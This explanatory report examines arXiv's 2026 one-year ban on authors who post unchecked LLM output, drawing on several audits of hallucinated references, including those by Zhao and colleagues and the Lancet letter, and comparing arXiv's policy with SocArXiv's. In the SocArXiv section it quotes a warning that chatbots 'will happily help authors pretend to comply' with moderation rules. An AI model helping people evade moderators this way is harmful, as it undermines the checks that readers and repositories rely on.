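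ICLR's response resembles the rule arXiv announced some months later. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that the organisers held reviewers responsible for whatever they submitted. The conference could reject a reviewer's own papers if their reviews contained false claims, hallucinated references or other signs of careless LLM use. The reviews also matter for arXiv's penalty because it relies on peer-reviewed venues to vet a banned author's later work.

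## Audits that count references to papers that do not exist

A hallucinated reference is better evidence of carelessness than a rise in submissions or the frequent use of words typical of chatbots, because an author who had looked for the cited work would have found nothing. Two large audits published in May 2026 searched for such references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), estimated that papers posted to four repositories, including arXiv, in 2025 contained nearly 150,000 of them. Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 in biomedical papers from a period of just over three years. Each audit covered about 2.5 million papers, but they used very different methods.

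### Why LLMs invent references

An LLM without a search tool often assembles a citation from pieces of real ones in its training text. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on a way of grouping customers by their purchases. One paper it listed, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", doesn't exist, though GPT-4.1 gave it four authors, a year, a real journal and page numbers. Two of the surnames belong to people who have written together, and part of the title matches a real article.

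The model did much better with famous papers. Niimi asked it for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Nineteen did not exist, and the other 81 were real, though most had some details wrong. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with citation count (a correlation of 0.75), and the details were nearly perfect above about 1,000 citations. A famous paper's title and authors appear in thousands of reference lists, so they recur often in the training text.

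*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, gives a mathematical reason to expect this. It shows that an LLM will make errors even if its training text contains none. For example, a model can't work out birthdays from any pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. The page numbers of a little-cited paper are presumably the same kind of fact.

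*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that ten models without a search tool invented between 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of their references. Published papers contain a far smaller share of invented references, because authors still find most of their references in other ways or check the ones a chatbot gives them.

### How an audit finds them

Audit software extracts every reference from a paper, separates the title from the authors, journal and year, and searches for the work in databases of published research. It has to allow for typing errors. Zhao and colleagues, for example, accepted a match if the two titles differed by three or fewer single-character changes. They also used an LLM to set aside news articles, policy documents and other works that scholarly databases don't cover. They then searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% of references that still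 had no match.

Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented paper can get an entry. The team therefore accepted such an entry only if at least three papers cited the work. They found that entries for nonexistent publications have multiplied since 2024, which will make future audits harder.

Many references that software can't match are real. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, checked 5,514 references in 50 surveys of AI research and reported that 17% of them led nowhere. But by the paper's own breakdown, 78.5% of these "phantoms" were real works whose titles the software had garbled while reading the PDF. Only 48 references, less than 1% of the total, resembled nothing in the databases. The paper's later title is *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

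Even a small error rate causes trouble when nearly all references are real. Suppose that 3,000 of a million references are invented, and that a checker catches all of them but also flags 1% of the real ones:

997,000 × 1% = 9,970 false alarms

If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of real references, about 77% of the references it flagged would be real. An audit of 111 million references would then produce about 1.1 million false alarms, far too many to check by hand. If the error rate fell to 0.1%, a quarter of the flagged references would still be real.

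Current tools do much worse than 1% on difficult material. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 real references. The tool that caught the most problem references, 32 out of 33, also flagged 36 real ones. General-purpose chatbots aren't a safe substitute. The technology news site The Decoder reported that GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of legitimate citations as hallucinated.

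### The estimate for four repositories

Zhao and five colleagues, including arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, estimated the number of false alarms and subtracted it from their count. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a random 10% sample of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles.

Before ChatGPT, a small and fairly stable share of references had no match. LLMs can't have caused those, so the team treated that share as the false-alarm rate and attributed later increases to hallucination. If 0.5% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 0.9% have none now, the estimated hallucination rate is 0.4%. The actual model also allows for changes in what people cite:

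U(i,v,t) = α + ε(t) + γ(v) + η(i,v,t)

U is 1 if reference *i* in month *t*, to a work in venue *v*, has no match, and 0 if it has one. The term γ(v) accounts for venues that databases cover poorly, such as journals in other languages, and η is chance variation. The hallucination rate is ε(t), the change since November 2022. Multiplying ε(t) by the number of references in a month gives the number of hallucinated references. For the last months of 2025, the team extended the trend with an exponential curve, so the total of 146,932 is partly a projection.

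| Repository | Estimated share of references hallucinated, 2025 | Equivalent to one in |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN | 1.91% | 52 |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 256 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 370 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 476 |

The arXiv papers for which the team had source files list about 41 references each, so a rate of 0.39% means roughly 15 hallucinated references per 100 papers. Fewer papers than that are affected, because some contain several, but Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase came from papers with a small fraction of unmatched references rather than from a few papers with a large fraction. Times Higher Education quoted the research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson as saying that arXiv's ban "undoubtedly follows" from this study.

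The method can't show whether any particular reference is fake, and it assumes that the false-alarm rate would have stayed the same without LLMs. That assumption could be slightly wrong. For instance, databases take time to add new work, so the newest papers in the study may cite more real papers that the databases don't yet contain. The Google Scholar search should have caught most of these. The method also misses some fake references, because it counts a reference as real if its title is real, even when the chatbot made up the authors.

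Social science and computer science had the highest rates. This partly supports Semafor's claim that computer science is the worst affected, though social science is at least nearly as affected. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the social science papers all come from SSRN and the computer science papers from arXiv. Within arXiv, subject areas with more AI writing tended to have more hallucinated references (a moderate correlation of 0.44).

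The results also fit Ginsparg's view that new submitters cause much of the trouble. Before 2023, researchers whose papers had hallucinated references had published much less than those with comparable papers without them. By 2025 they had sharply increased their output and largely closed the gap. Rates of hallucinated references were highest among people writing alone or in small teams.

The team also had 30,981 submissions that arXiv rejected between January 2022 and August 2025. These had higher hallucination rates than accepted papers, but an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references still got past the moderators. Rejected papers are well under a tenth of submissions, so moderators caught a disproportionately large share of the non-existent references without examining reference lists in detail.

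Peer review didn't do much better. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. That is a poor sign for arXiv's plan to rely on peer-reviewed venues once an author's ban ends.

### The *Lancet* audit

Topaz and colleagues, a team led from Columbia University, looked for fabricated references in 2,471,758 open-access papers that PMC had added from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. Of the 125.6 million references in those papers, they checked the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each paper. When the paper with that number didn't match the citation, software screened out obvious formatting problems and an LLM screened out titles that an author had merely shortened or garbled. The team counted a remaining reference as fabricated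 only if a search of four databases found no such work.

The audit's final count was 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 results and judged 91% correct, so a few hundred of the 4,046 may be mistakes. The team did not measure how many fabricated references the audit missed.

The audit by Topaz and colleagues probably missed most invented references. An invented paper has no PubMed number, so the audit could catch a reference to it only if the reference carried one anyway, typically a number belonging to another paper. Topaz and colleagues describe the excluded 23% of references as mainly websites, books and reports. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argued that the most blatant fakes are probably in that group, and gave an example of a paper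 with at least nine invented references whose identifiers led nowhere.

A comparison with the other audit supports this. The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, or 0.013% of references at about 39 checked per paper. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for PMC in 2025, about 20 times the *Lancet* rate.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
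|---|---|---|
| Source of papers | arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PMC | PMC only |
| References | 111 million | 97.1 million checked |
| Method | Rise in unmatched titles since November 2022 | Individual references that failed every check |
| Result | About 147,000 in 2025 | 4,046 from January 2023 to February 2026 |

The *Lancet* audit found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of papers affected therefore rose about tenfold. The letter's fabrication rate, which counts references rather than papers, rose more than twelvefold.

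| Per 10,000 papers | 2023 | Early 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a fabricated reference | 3.5 | 36.1 | 10 times |
| Fabricated references | about 4 | 56.9 | 14 times |

Fabricated references increased faster than affected papers because the average affected paper contained more of them, about 1.1 in 2023 and about 1.6 in early 2026. The letter's "more than 12 times" fits the last quarter of 2025, when the rate was 51.3. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, applied that figure to all of 2025, which overstates the year's average because the rate was still rising.

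The letter doesn't establish that LLMs caused the rise. Practical Neurology notes that the letter also considered paper mills and deliberate misconduct. LLMs are the most likely main cause given the timing, because the rate was flat throughout 2023 and began to rise sharply in mid-2024. Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked "considerable details about the methods". That makes the exact rate hard to judge, but a constant flaw in the software wouldn't produce a tenfold rise.

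News reports on arXiv's penalty, such as The Next Web's, used these figures to show the scale of the problem, but the audit included no arXiv papers. Zhao and colleagues provide the estimate relevant to arXiv.

### *Nature*'s hand-checked sample

*Nature*'s news team had already done a smaller study with more checking by hand, described in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026). Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software, ran its tool on more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious and found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. In another 22, the flagged references were real, and the remaining 13 were unclear.

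If 65 in 4,000 is typical, about 1.6% of publications have an invalid reference, or more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million that appeared in 2025. This estimate is probably too low, because the journalists stopped at 100, although the tool had found some risk in a few hundred more, and because smaller publishers have less money for checking.

The 1.6% is about seven times the *Lancet* audit's rate for the same year, one in 458. Zhao's estimate is much higher and implies more than ten hallucinated references per 100 papers in PMC. The audits all show that the problem has grown quickly since 2024, but their estimates of its size differ by a factor of ten or more.

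Grounded AI told *Nature* that its tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. arXiv also receives papers before any editor has seen them.

### Conference papers

The best-known cases in computer science come from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. The detection company GPTZero scanned 300 of the submissions. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues reported that 50 of the 300 contained at least one hallucinated reference. Three to five reviewers had already read each paper, and some of the papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10.

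Fifty out of 300 is 17%, but this is a poor estimate for the conference as a whole. In its article, GPTZero doesn't explain how it chose the 300. Its definition of a fake reference is also broader than the one used in the two large audits. One of the highest-rated papers cited a real work with an entirely wrong list of authors, a reference that Zhao and colleagues would have counted as real.

ICLR then had all submissions screened. According to Naddaf and Quill, GPTZero checked more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 of them, in about 1,000 submissions. ICLR's organisers later wrote that the system had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged real papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. At least three people therefore looked at each flagged submission, and the organisers rejected every one with a confirmed hallucinated reference. They haven't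 published how many they rejected for this, but they desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for all violations combined, so confirmed cases made up at most 4% of submissions, unless many authors withdrew their papers first.

Accepted papers also contain hallucinated references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 such papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Nature* puts the rates at about 0.3% of papers in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two likely hallucinated references in 2025. That count includes real works cited with badly wrong author lists, which partly explains the higher figure.

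### What a hallucinated reference proves

These audits measure something close to the fault arXiv punishes, which submission counts and estimates of AI text can't do. A reference to a nonexistent paper means at least one citation went unchecked.

A reference to a nonexistent paper doesn't always mean that the author used an LLM, because people also copy invented references from earlier papers. Tay cites a survey in which 41.5% of 97 researchers said they pasted ready-made citation entries without checking them. Someone who did that could cite a hallucinated work without using an LLM. This is careless too, but arXiv's rule requires proof that the authors failed to check an LLM's output.

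A single fake reference is also weak evidence about the rest of a paper. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fake references, although one had 18 out of 30. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former medical journal editors, argued in a commentary on the letter that journals should retract any paper with a fake reference. Topaz prefers a correction when the reference is incidental to the findings. He told Retraction Watch that many cases were "likely honest mistakes by authors who used AI tools without verifying the output". Such mistakes are grounds for a ban under arXiv's rule.

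### A sign that may fade

Hallucinated references come mostly from chatbots that cite from memory. Tay explains that academic search tools such as Consensus and Undermind first search a database, label each paper they find, and require the LLM to cite by label. Ordinary software then checks every label in the draft against the list and has the LLM try again if one isn't on it. Tay ran 100 references from the two tools through a checker, which flagged seven. All seven referred to real papers but had faulty details.

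The software can't tell whether a source supports the sentence that cites it, so a paper could misrepresent half its sources and still pass every audit described here. Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of error more common than invented references and much harder to detect.

Better tools had not reduced the number of hallucinated references by early 2026. Zhao and colleagues found no levelling off in 2025, and the rate in the *Lancet* audit was still rising in the last seven weeks it covered. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, confirmed three hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a leading conference in the field, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. But papers appear months after their authors write them, so these figures reflect the tools and habits of 2025 or earlier.

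Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about four cents each and released their software for anyone to use. Careful authors can use it to catch mistakes, but someone who hasn't read their own AI-written paper can also use it to remove the evidence by finding and deleting the fake references. arXiv's ban gives that person a good reason to do so.

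## How arXiv moved from a surge to penalties

The one-year ban was the fourth new rule arXiv announced in less than seven months. The earlier three required peer review for some kinds of paper, an endorsement for new authors and an English version of every paper. They gave moderators fewer submissions to read or made submissions easier to judge, but an author who ignored them lost only the chance to post that paper.

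### Peer review for surveys and position papers

Since 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has required proof of peer review for review articles and position papers. arXiv complained of an "unmanageable influx", and 404 Media quoted it as saying that it received "hundreds of review articles every month".

arXiv tightened its rules on surveys first. They need no new data or proofs, so a chatbot can put one together from published abstracts. arXiv had never accepted many surveys, and made exceptions mainly when one was of academic interest and came from a known researcher. With hundreds arriving each month, moderators had to judge the merit of each one, which is close to refereeing. Under the new rule, a journal or conference makes that judgment, and the moderator only checks for proof of acceptance. arXiv wanted to free its moderators for papers with new results, and said other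 sections might adopt the same rule if they saw a similar rise.

The rule covered only a small share of submissions, since even 900 surveys a month would have been under 4% of the 26,000 papers that arXiv received in September 2025. An author could still submit an AI-written paper that claimed a new result, such as Wimmer's 54-second experiment, or send a survey to another section. Researchers with a good survey had to wait for a journal or conference to accept it, which can take months in a field where surveys date quickly.

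### Endorsement for new authors

Until January 2026, a first-time author with an email address from a university or research institute could submit to arXiv without anyone vouching for them. Since 21 January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt.

AI was an explicit reason for this rule. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer at the University of Amsterdam who then chaired arXiv's Editorial Advisory Council, said that fraudulent submissions were increasing and that a large fraction of them were AI-generated. He said the rule was "mostly to try and discourage very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish (Library Learning Space, 2026, excerpting a report in *Science*).

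Ginsparg had worried about the email rule three months earlier, after a chatbot advised his son to register with an institutional address. Singh pointed out that alumni, hospital staff and people on departmental mailing lists can have such addresses without doing any research. Singh's article called for discussing whether all first-time submissions should go through colleagues or co-authors who could vouch for a paper's reasoning. arXiv adopted something similar in January.

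The endorsement rule only screens newcomers, though, and many careless authors are not new. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, an audit by Zhao and colleagues, only about a third of the arXiv papers with hallucinated references appear to have had a last author with no publications before 2023. The rule also stops applying once an author has posted in a section, so they can post later papers there without another endorsement. Meanwhile, genuine researchers without academic contacts now have to find someone willing to endorse them.

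### The English-language rule

arXiv announced on 21 November 2025, according to the translation-industry site Slator, that every paper would need a full English version. Until then an English abstract had been enough. Authors can still submit in another language if they add a translation. Feder (2026), writing in *Physics Today*, gives 11 February 2026 as the date the rule took effect.

AI influenced this rule only indirectly. Wijers told Feder that arXiv's editorial board had discussed it for several years, and that it decided to act because submissions had grown and adequate translation software had become available for free. Feder attributes the growth partly to AI-written papers. But moderators were unable to judge papers in languages they couldn't read long before chatbots existed. Papers in other languages made up about 1% of submissions, or roughly 240 a month based on Feder's average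 of 24,000, so translating them could do little about the surge.

The rule may even have increased the amount of machine-written text on arXiv, because authors may use AI to translate. Slashdot, summarising a report in *Nature*, quotes Wijers as calling AI translation "good but not good enough" and advising authors to check it. That advice has mattered more since May, because a chatbot's closing offer to adjust the tone, if pasted in with the translation, is the kind of meta-comment that can lead to a ban.

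Researchers objected to the English rule more than to any earlier change, according to arXiv's administrators. The announcement drew more than 45 hostile comments within several weeks, many from French mathematicians. Some areas of mathematics still use French, and Feder mentions a 2005 French paper on algebraic geometry with 1,212 citations. Some critics offered to moderate papers in other languages. Sigurðsson replied that the server could accept more foreign-language papers because moderators could assess the translation. Wijers expects the rule to be temporary.

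### From screening to punishment

Under these rules a careless author still had little to lose. If moderators declined a paper, the author could try another server or quickly write a new paper with a chatbot. The paper also had a good chance of getting through, since arXiv's moderators missed most nonexistent references. Now a failed attempt can lead to a one-year ban. The ban also covers people the earlier rules missed, including established authors and anyone submitting an ordinary research paper in English.

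However, a penalty requires more work per case. A moderator can turn away a survey in seconds if it lacks proof of peer review, without having to show that the author did anything wrong. A ban requires documented evidence and a section chair's agreement, and the author may appeal. Bans can reduce the moderators' work only if they discourage many more careless papers than they punish.

How much the ban can reduce AI slop depends partly on how many people produce it. Brian Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science, told Nature that he had "informal evidence" that a small number of people produce much of it. If he is right, a few bans could remove a lot of papers. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that hallucinated references are spread thinly over many papers. Both could be true, because mass-producing worthless papers is a different problem from an otherwise careful researcher trusting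 a chatbot once. The ban applies to both, but it seems better suited to the first.

Sigurðsson told CERN Courier why arXiv doesn't simply rely on better software. He said there were plenty of possible tools, but testing them and building them into a working system takes a lot of effort, and they have a "short useful lifetime" because AI changes and users adapt to arXiv's measures. arXiv can hold authors responsible for checking their papers without depending on any particular detector, but it still needs some way to find authors who didn't check.

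### What penalties existed before

When Dietterich announced the ban, he wrote that arXiv had "recently clarified our penalties". He told Nature that arXiv already penalised various violations of its Code of Conduct, but until recently had no standard penalty for inappropriate use of generative AI. This fits the written rules, which allowed warnings, suspensions and a requirement to publish in conventional journals first. arXiv could also scrutinise an author's later submissions and withdraw an already posted paper that broke its policies.

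The written rules did not tell authors how long a suspension would last, or whether a single invented reference could lead to one. "Clarified" is a fair word for the change to arXiv's powers, which was slight. The change was much larger for authors, since a possible suspension at arXiv's discretion became a stated one-year penalty for a first offence. According to CERN Courier, recent internal discussions had been about applying the existing rules consistently to AI-generated content.

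Dietterich also told Nature that arXiv was publicising the sanction to deter people, which made the announcement an important part of the policy. Yet arXiv's leadership seems not to have been ready for it. Ars Technica (2026) asked for confirmation, and on 16 May a comment under its report relayed an email from arXiv's head, who wrote that decision-making on the issue was "in flux". The following Monday, four days after Dietterich's thread, the leadership confirmed that the ban was official policy. If some details were still unsettled in May, that may explain why Sigurðsson described milder terms in July.

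### The moderators' workload

The number of papers alone doesn't fully explain the "major strain" that Sigurðsson described, although CERN Courier names volume as the pressure behind the ban. Licia Verde, who chairs arXiv's Science Advisory Council, told Feder that about 300 volunteers moderate submissions. With 24,000 papers a month, that is an average of 80 each. Wijers spent about 30 seconds on a paper when he moderated high-energy astrophysics, and at that speed 80 papers take 40 minutes a month. Moderators of busy computer science categories have far more than 80, but many of the others could manage even if submissions doubled.

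The time per paper matters more. Fluent LLM text has undermined what Ginsparg called the "one look approximation to peer review", so moderators have to read some papers more closely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one paper in ten now takes ten minutes:

72 papers × 0.5 minutes + 8 papers × 10 minutes = 116 minutes

The monthly workload nearly triples even with no extra submissions, so fluent papers with no substance are a bigger burden than one would expect from their number.

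Dietterich's explanation was about trust. He told Nature that researchers rely too much on LLMs and spend too little time examining the results. If they miss such simple things, he asked, "what else are they not checking for?" He said some of the AI-generated material comes from paper mills. He also said that AI slop is most common in the section where he heads moderation, which posts around half of the papers submitted to arXiv, though he did not compare rates between fields. He described that section's authors as early adopters of LLMs and "the earlier abusers of it".

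Ginsparg called LLMs "an existential threat to the entire enterprise" in October 2025. His alarm helps explain why arXiv tightened its rules, but it is weaker evidence of why arXiv chose a ban. The measures in Singh's article were endorsements, more obstacles in the busiest categories and better tools for moderators. Ginsparg was also building filters to detect dense text, unusual patterns of common words, chatbot-style bullet points and traces of machine translation. None of these measures punishes an author, so the idea of a fixed penalty seems to have come later, or from someone else.

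### The audit published six days earlier

Zhao and colleagues' audit is dated 8 May 2026, and Dietterich announced the ban on 14 May. That timing fits Richardson's remark to Times Higher Education that the ban "undoubtedly follows" from the audit.

There is good circumstantial evidence for a connection. Ginsparg co-wrote the audit, and it used rejected submissions that arXiv had never made public, so people at arXiv had presumably known about the project for some time and may have seen its results before 8 May. The audit estimated that arXiv papers posted in August 2025 contained 3,353 hallucinated references, and that rejected submissions had hallucinated references at about 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones. Hallucinated references were also the first example of unacceptable evidence in Dietterich's thread.

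"Undoubtedly" is still too strong. Dietterich cited no study in his thread, and the audit didn't measure his other example, the meta-comment. He described the penalties as already clarified, so arXiv had probably begun working on them before the audit appeared. The audit also doesn't recommend a penalty of this kind. Zhao and colleagues call hallucinated references a "systems-level concern" rather than a problem of individual carelessness, because so many papers contain a few. The audit probably strengthened the case for acting and may have affected the timing, but the moderators' difficulties had been growing since 2023 and would have given arXiv a reason to act even without the audit.

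### GPTZero's claim and the *Organization Science* study

The detection company GPTZero (2026) credits its research with "a major role in motivating this decision". In January 2026 it reported more than 100 hallucinated references in papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It had also scanned submissions to ICLR. *Fortune* and *TechCrunch* covered the NeurIPS story, and Kyunghyun Cho, a well-known computer scientist at New York University, publicly acknowledged faulty citations in one of his papers.

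These scans attracted attention in the part of computer science that Dietterich knows best, so they may well have influenced him. But GPTZero quotes nobody from arXiv confirming that they did, and it benefits from the claim because it sells a tool for finding hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues cite both of its conference scans as earlier work, which is the best evidence of its influence, though indirect. GPTZero's results also support arXiv's insistence on human confirmation, because its tool flagged 90 of 300 ICLR submissions but people found a hallucinated reference in only 50 of the 90.

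The 42% rise at *Organization Science* has no visible connection with arXiv's decision. arXiv's announcements of its new rules do not cite the journal's study, and Dietterich and Sigurðsson attributed the ban to what authors were submitting to arXiv. The study was published less than three weeks before the ban, which gave reporters a convenient recent figure. Semafor reported the two together the morning after Dietterich's thread, and ScienceAlert later did the same. Semafor did not explicitly say that the rise had led to the ban, but readers of its short item could easily assume it had.

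The closest link came after the ban, in August 2026, when Kusumegi and colleagues, whose *Science* study Ginsparg had co-written, cited the journal's findings. They were discussing whether AI raises researchers' output, not how arXiv should treat careless authors.

### SocArXiv's different answer

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, faced the same problem and also began by excluding one kind of paper. In November 2025 it stopped accepting most papers about AI itself, such as tests of AI models and theories about AI's future. It made exceptions for peer-reviewed work and, case by case, for studies of AI's effects on society. Philip Cohen, SocArXiv's director, said the pause would relieve moderators, encourage people writing such papers to go elsewhere and give his team time to write a policy.

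A paper's subject is a crude guide to how its author wrote it, so the pause covered a careful study of a language model but not an AI-written essay on family structure. SocArXiv had also begun requiring authors to link an ORCID account, a personal identifier for researchers, which helps moderators check that an author is a real person with a consistent identity.

The *AI Policy* (2026) that SocArXiv adopted on 8 March deals with how authors use AI, and is stricter about this than arXiv:

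| | arXiv | SocArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written text that the author has checked | Allowed | Not allowed if used verbatim, but AI translation and copy-editing are |
| Disclosure | Expected for significant use | Required, and a missing or implausible disclosure is grounds for rejection |
| Output that the author has not checked | One-year ban for a single confirmed case | Unacceptable, with author bans for fraud, plagiarism, misrepresentation or repeated violations |
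| Basis for decisions | For a ban, incontrovertible evidence | Moderators' judgment, guided by a list of warning signs |

SocArXiv's warning signs include grand theories without evidence, "fanciful equations", untestable claims, and papers broken into many short sections with bullet points. An enthusiastic amateur could produce all of these without a chatbot. SocArXiv accepts the risk of mistaking such work for AI output, and says it won't promise perfectly consistent decisions. This is reasonable for an ordinary rejection, since the author can appeal or use another server. arXiv needs firmer proof because its penalty lasts a year and extends to co-authors.

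SocArXiv is also small enough to depend on human judgment. It accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, 20% more than in 2024, according to Cohen. arXiv received about that many submissions every four days in September 2025. Cohen writes that SocArXiv's moderators "will not defer to automated systems", although the policy allows machine assessment of papers. arXiv, by contrast, uses a detection algorithm to decide which submissions need a closer look.

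Cohen warns that chatbots can read any detailed rule too and "will happily help authors pretend to comply". That is a good reason to leave moderators some discretion, because deleting a forbidden phrase is easier than supplying a missing argument. The engineering server engrXiv has since adopted a version of SocArXiv's policy. It holds suspect papers for longer and bans authors for repeated violations.

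## After the ban: enforcement, objections and submission numbers

arXiv does not seem to have published how many authors it has banned since May 2026, how many of them appealed, or who they were. The nearest thing to a figure is one sentence in a Chinese summary of *Nature*'s October report on arXiv. The summary, on the news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), mentions that in May arXiv banned a group of authors whose papers had hallucinated references. It gives no number, and the sentence comes in a list of arXiv's new rules, so it may only be a loose description of Dietterich's announcement.

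Sigurðsson told CERN Courier in July that the peer-review condition typically ends after three papers, which sounds like it comes from experience with real cases. But those cases could have been older suspensions, since arXiv could already suspend people before it had a fixed penalty.

The missing count of bans matters because arXiv publicised the penalty to deter people. Authors who never hear of anyone being banned may conclude that the risk is small. arXiv could publish a yearly total without naming anyone.

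### How many cases the rule could produce

The audits of hallucinated references give a rough idea of how many papers could break the rule. arXiv now receives about 40,000 submissions a month. If the share of affected papers were the same as in the *Lancet* audit for early 2026, one in 277, that would mean:

40,000 ÷ 277 = 144 papers a month

Other audits imply very different numbers:

| Source of the rate | Share of papers affected | Cases per month at 40,000 submissions |
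|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* audit, 2025 | 1 in 458 | 87 |
| *Lancet* audit, early 2026 | 1 in 277 | 144 |
| *Nature*'s hand-checked sample, 2025 | 1.6% | 640 |
| Zhao and colleagues' estimate for arXiv, 2025 | about 9% | 3,750 |

The last row needs an extra step because Zhao and colleagues estimated the number of hallucinated references, not the number of papers containing them. Their rate works out to roughly 15 hallucinated references per 100 arXiv papers, or 6,000 a month. The *Lancet* audit found an average of 1.6 per affected paper in early 2026, and dividing by that gives 3,750 affected papers a month.

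The estimate of 144 assumes that arXiv's authors are as careful as authors in biomedicine and that the rate has not changed since February 2026. Both assumptions probably make it too low, and so does the *Lancet* audit's method, which missed most invented references. The higher estimates are closer to the real number of affected papers, but not necessarily to the number of bans arXiv could impose, because someone has to find each fake reference and rule out an ordinary mistake. None of the figures includes papers with leftover chatbot remarks.

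### Whether arXiv can afford to enforce the ban

Reese Richardson, the research-integrity specialist, supports the aim of the ban but doubts it will work. He told Times Higher Education that staff must judge each case and answer each appeal, which he expects to be "quite onerous" even if arXiv pursues only a small fraction of cases. If it pursues very few, authors will have little reason to start checking their references. He has the same concern about fabricated results, plagiarism and nonsense, which are often harder to prove than a fake reference.

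Going by the estimates above, he seems right about the workload if the true number of cases is near the top of the range. Suppose each case takes an hour in total. At 144 cases a month, arXiv's roughly 300 moderators would each spend about half an hour a month on them. At 3,750 cases, they would each spend more than 12 hours a month, which is a lot for volunteers.

Section chairs would run out of time sooner, because a chair must confirm every ban. Computer science accounts for about half of arXiv's papers, so even the estimate of 144 cases a month would give its chair about 72, or more than three every working day.

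arXiv could pursue only the worst papers. In the *Lancet* audit, 9% of affected papers had three or more fabricated references. Applied to the 144, that would leave about 13 cases a month. It would also spare most people who trusted a chatbot once. But authors would then have little to fear from a single fake reference, although Dietterich's announcement implies that one is enough.

Richardson's point about deterrence is weaker for people who submit many papers. Suppose only one affected paper in 50 leads to a ban. An author who posts one such paper has a 2% chance of losing a year. For an author who posts ten, the chance of at least one ban is

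1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

Even occasional enforcement could therefore discourage people who mass-produce papers, unless they remove the evidence first. A small risk of a one-year ban may also be enough to make ordinary researchers check their reference lists, since checking takes little time by comparison. That depends on authors knowing that arXiv does ban people.

The ban also hurts researchers more in some fields than in others. Richardson says that in computer science and AI, arXiv is arguably taking over the role of competitive journals and conferences, so having a paper there can be "a status-conferring accomplishment". That status gives people a reason to post worthless papers and makes exclusion a serious penalty. It also puts arXiv in what he calls "a tricky situation", because its stated mission is to share research quickly and freely, not to check its quality.

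### Paper mills and honest mistakes

Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, defends the ban. She told Times Higher Education that research has many rules but few ways to enforce them. In her view, the measure is "aimed mainly at paper mills rather than legitimate authors", who can appeal. In her research, she found that some people post preprints to increase citation counts, and that paper mills had previously offered many conference submissions for sale.

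Dietterich's wording covers any author who didn't check an LLM's output, though paper mills may well be the main target. Many of the papers it applies to probably did not come from mills, since Topaz attributed many of the cases in the *Lancet* audit to honest mistakes. A mill also has more reason than an individual researcher to run every paper through reference-checking software before selling it. When a mill misses an error, arXiv bans the customers who bought authorship. That could reduce demand, but the mill can still sell to others.

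The right of appeal protects authors, but it's hard to know how much. When an author appeals a declined paper, arXiv issues a final decision without feedback. If appeals against bans work the same way, a banned author may never learn why an explanation failed. An author with a good explanation, such as having copied the fake reference from someone else's published bibliography, needs a fair hearing.

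According to Futurism's *Check Your Work* (2026), "a vocal minority" of academics argue that they should be able to write research with AI without being held responsible for claims it invents. This is the least convincing objection. Readers can't question a chatbot about a paper, so nobody would be responsible for an invented result if the authors weren't.

### Banning every co-author

Vitomir Kovanovic has a more limited objection in ScienceAlert, where he considers it harsh to ban every member of a large team. A statistician who ran one analysis may never have seen the reference list, and a doctoral student can hardly insist on checking a supervisor's paragraphs.

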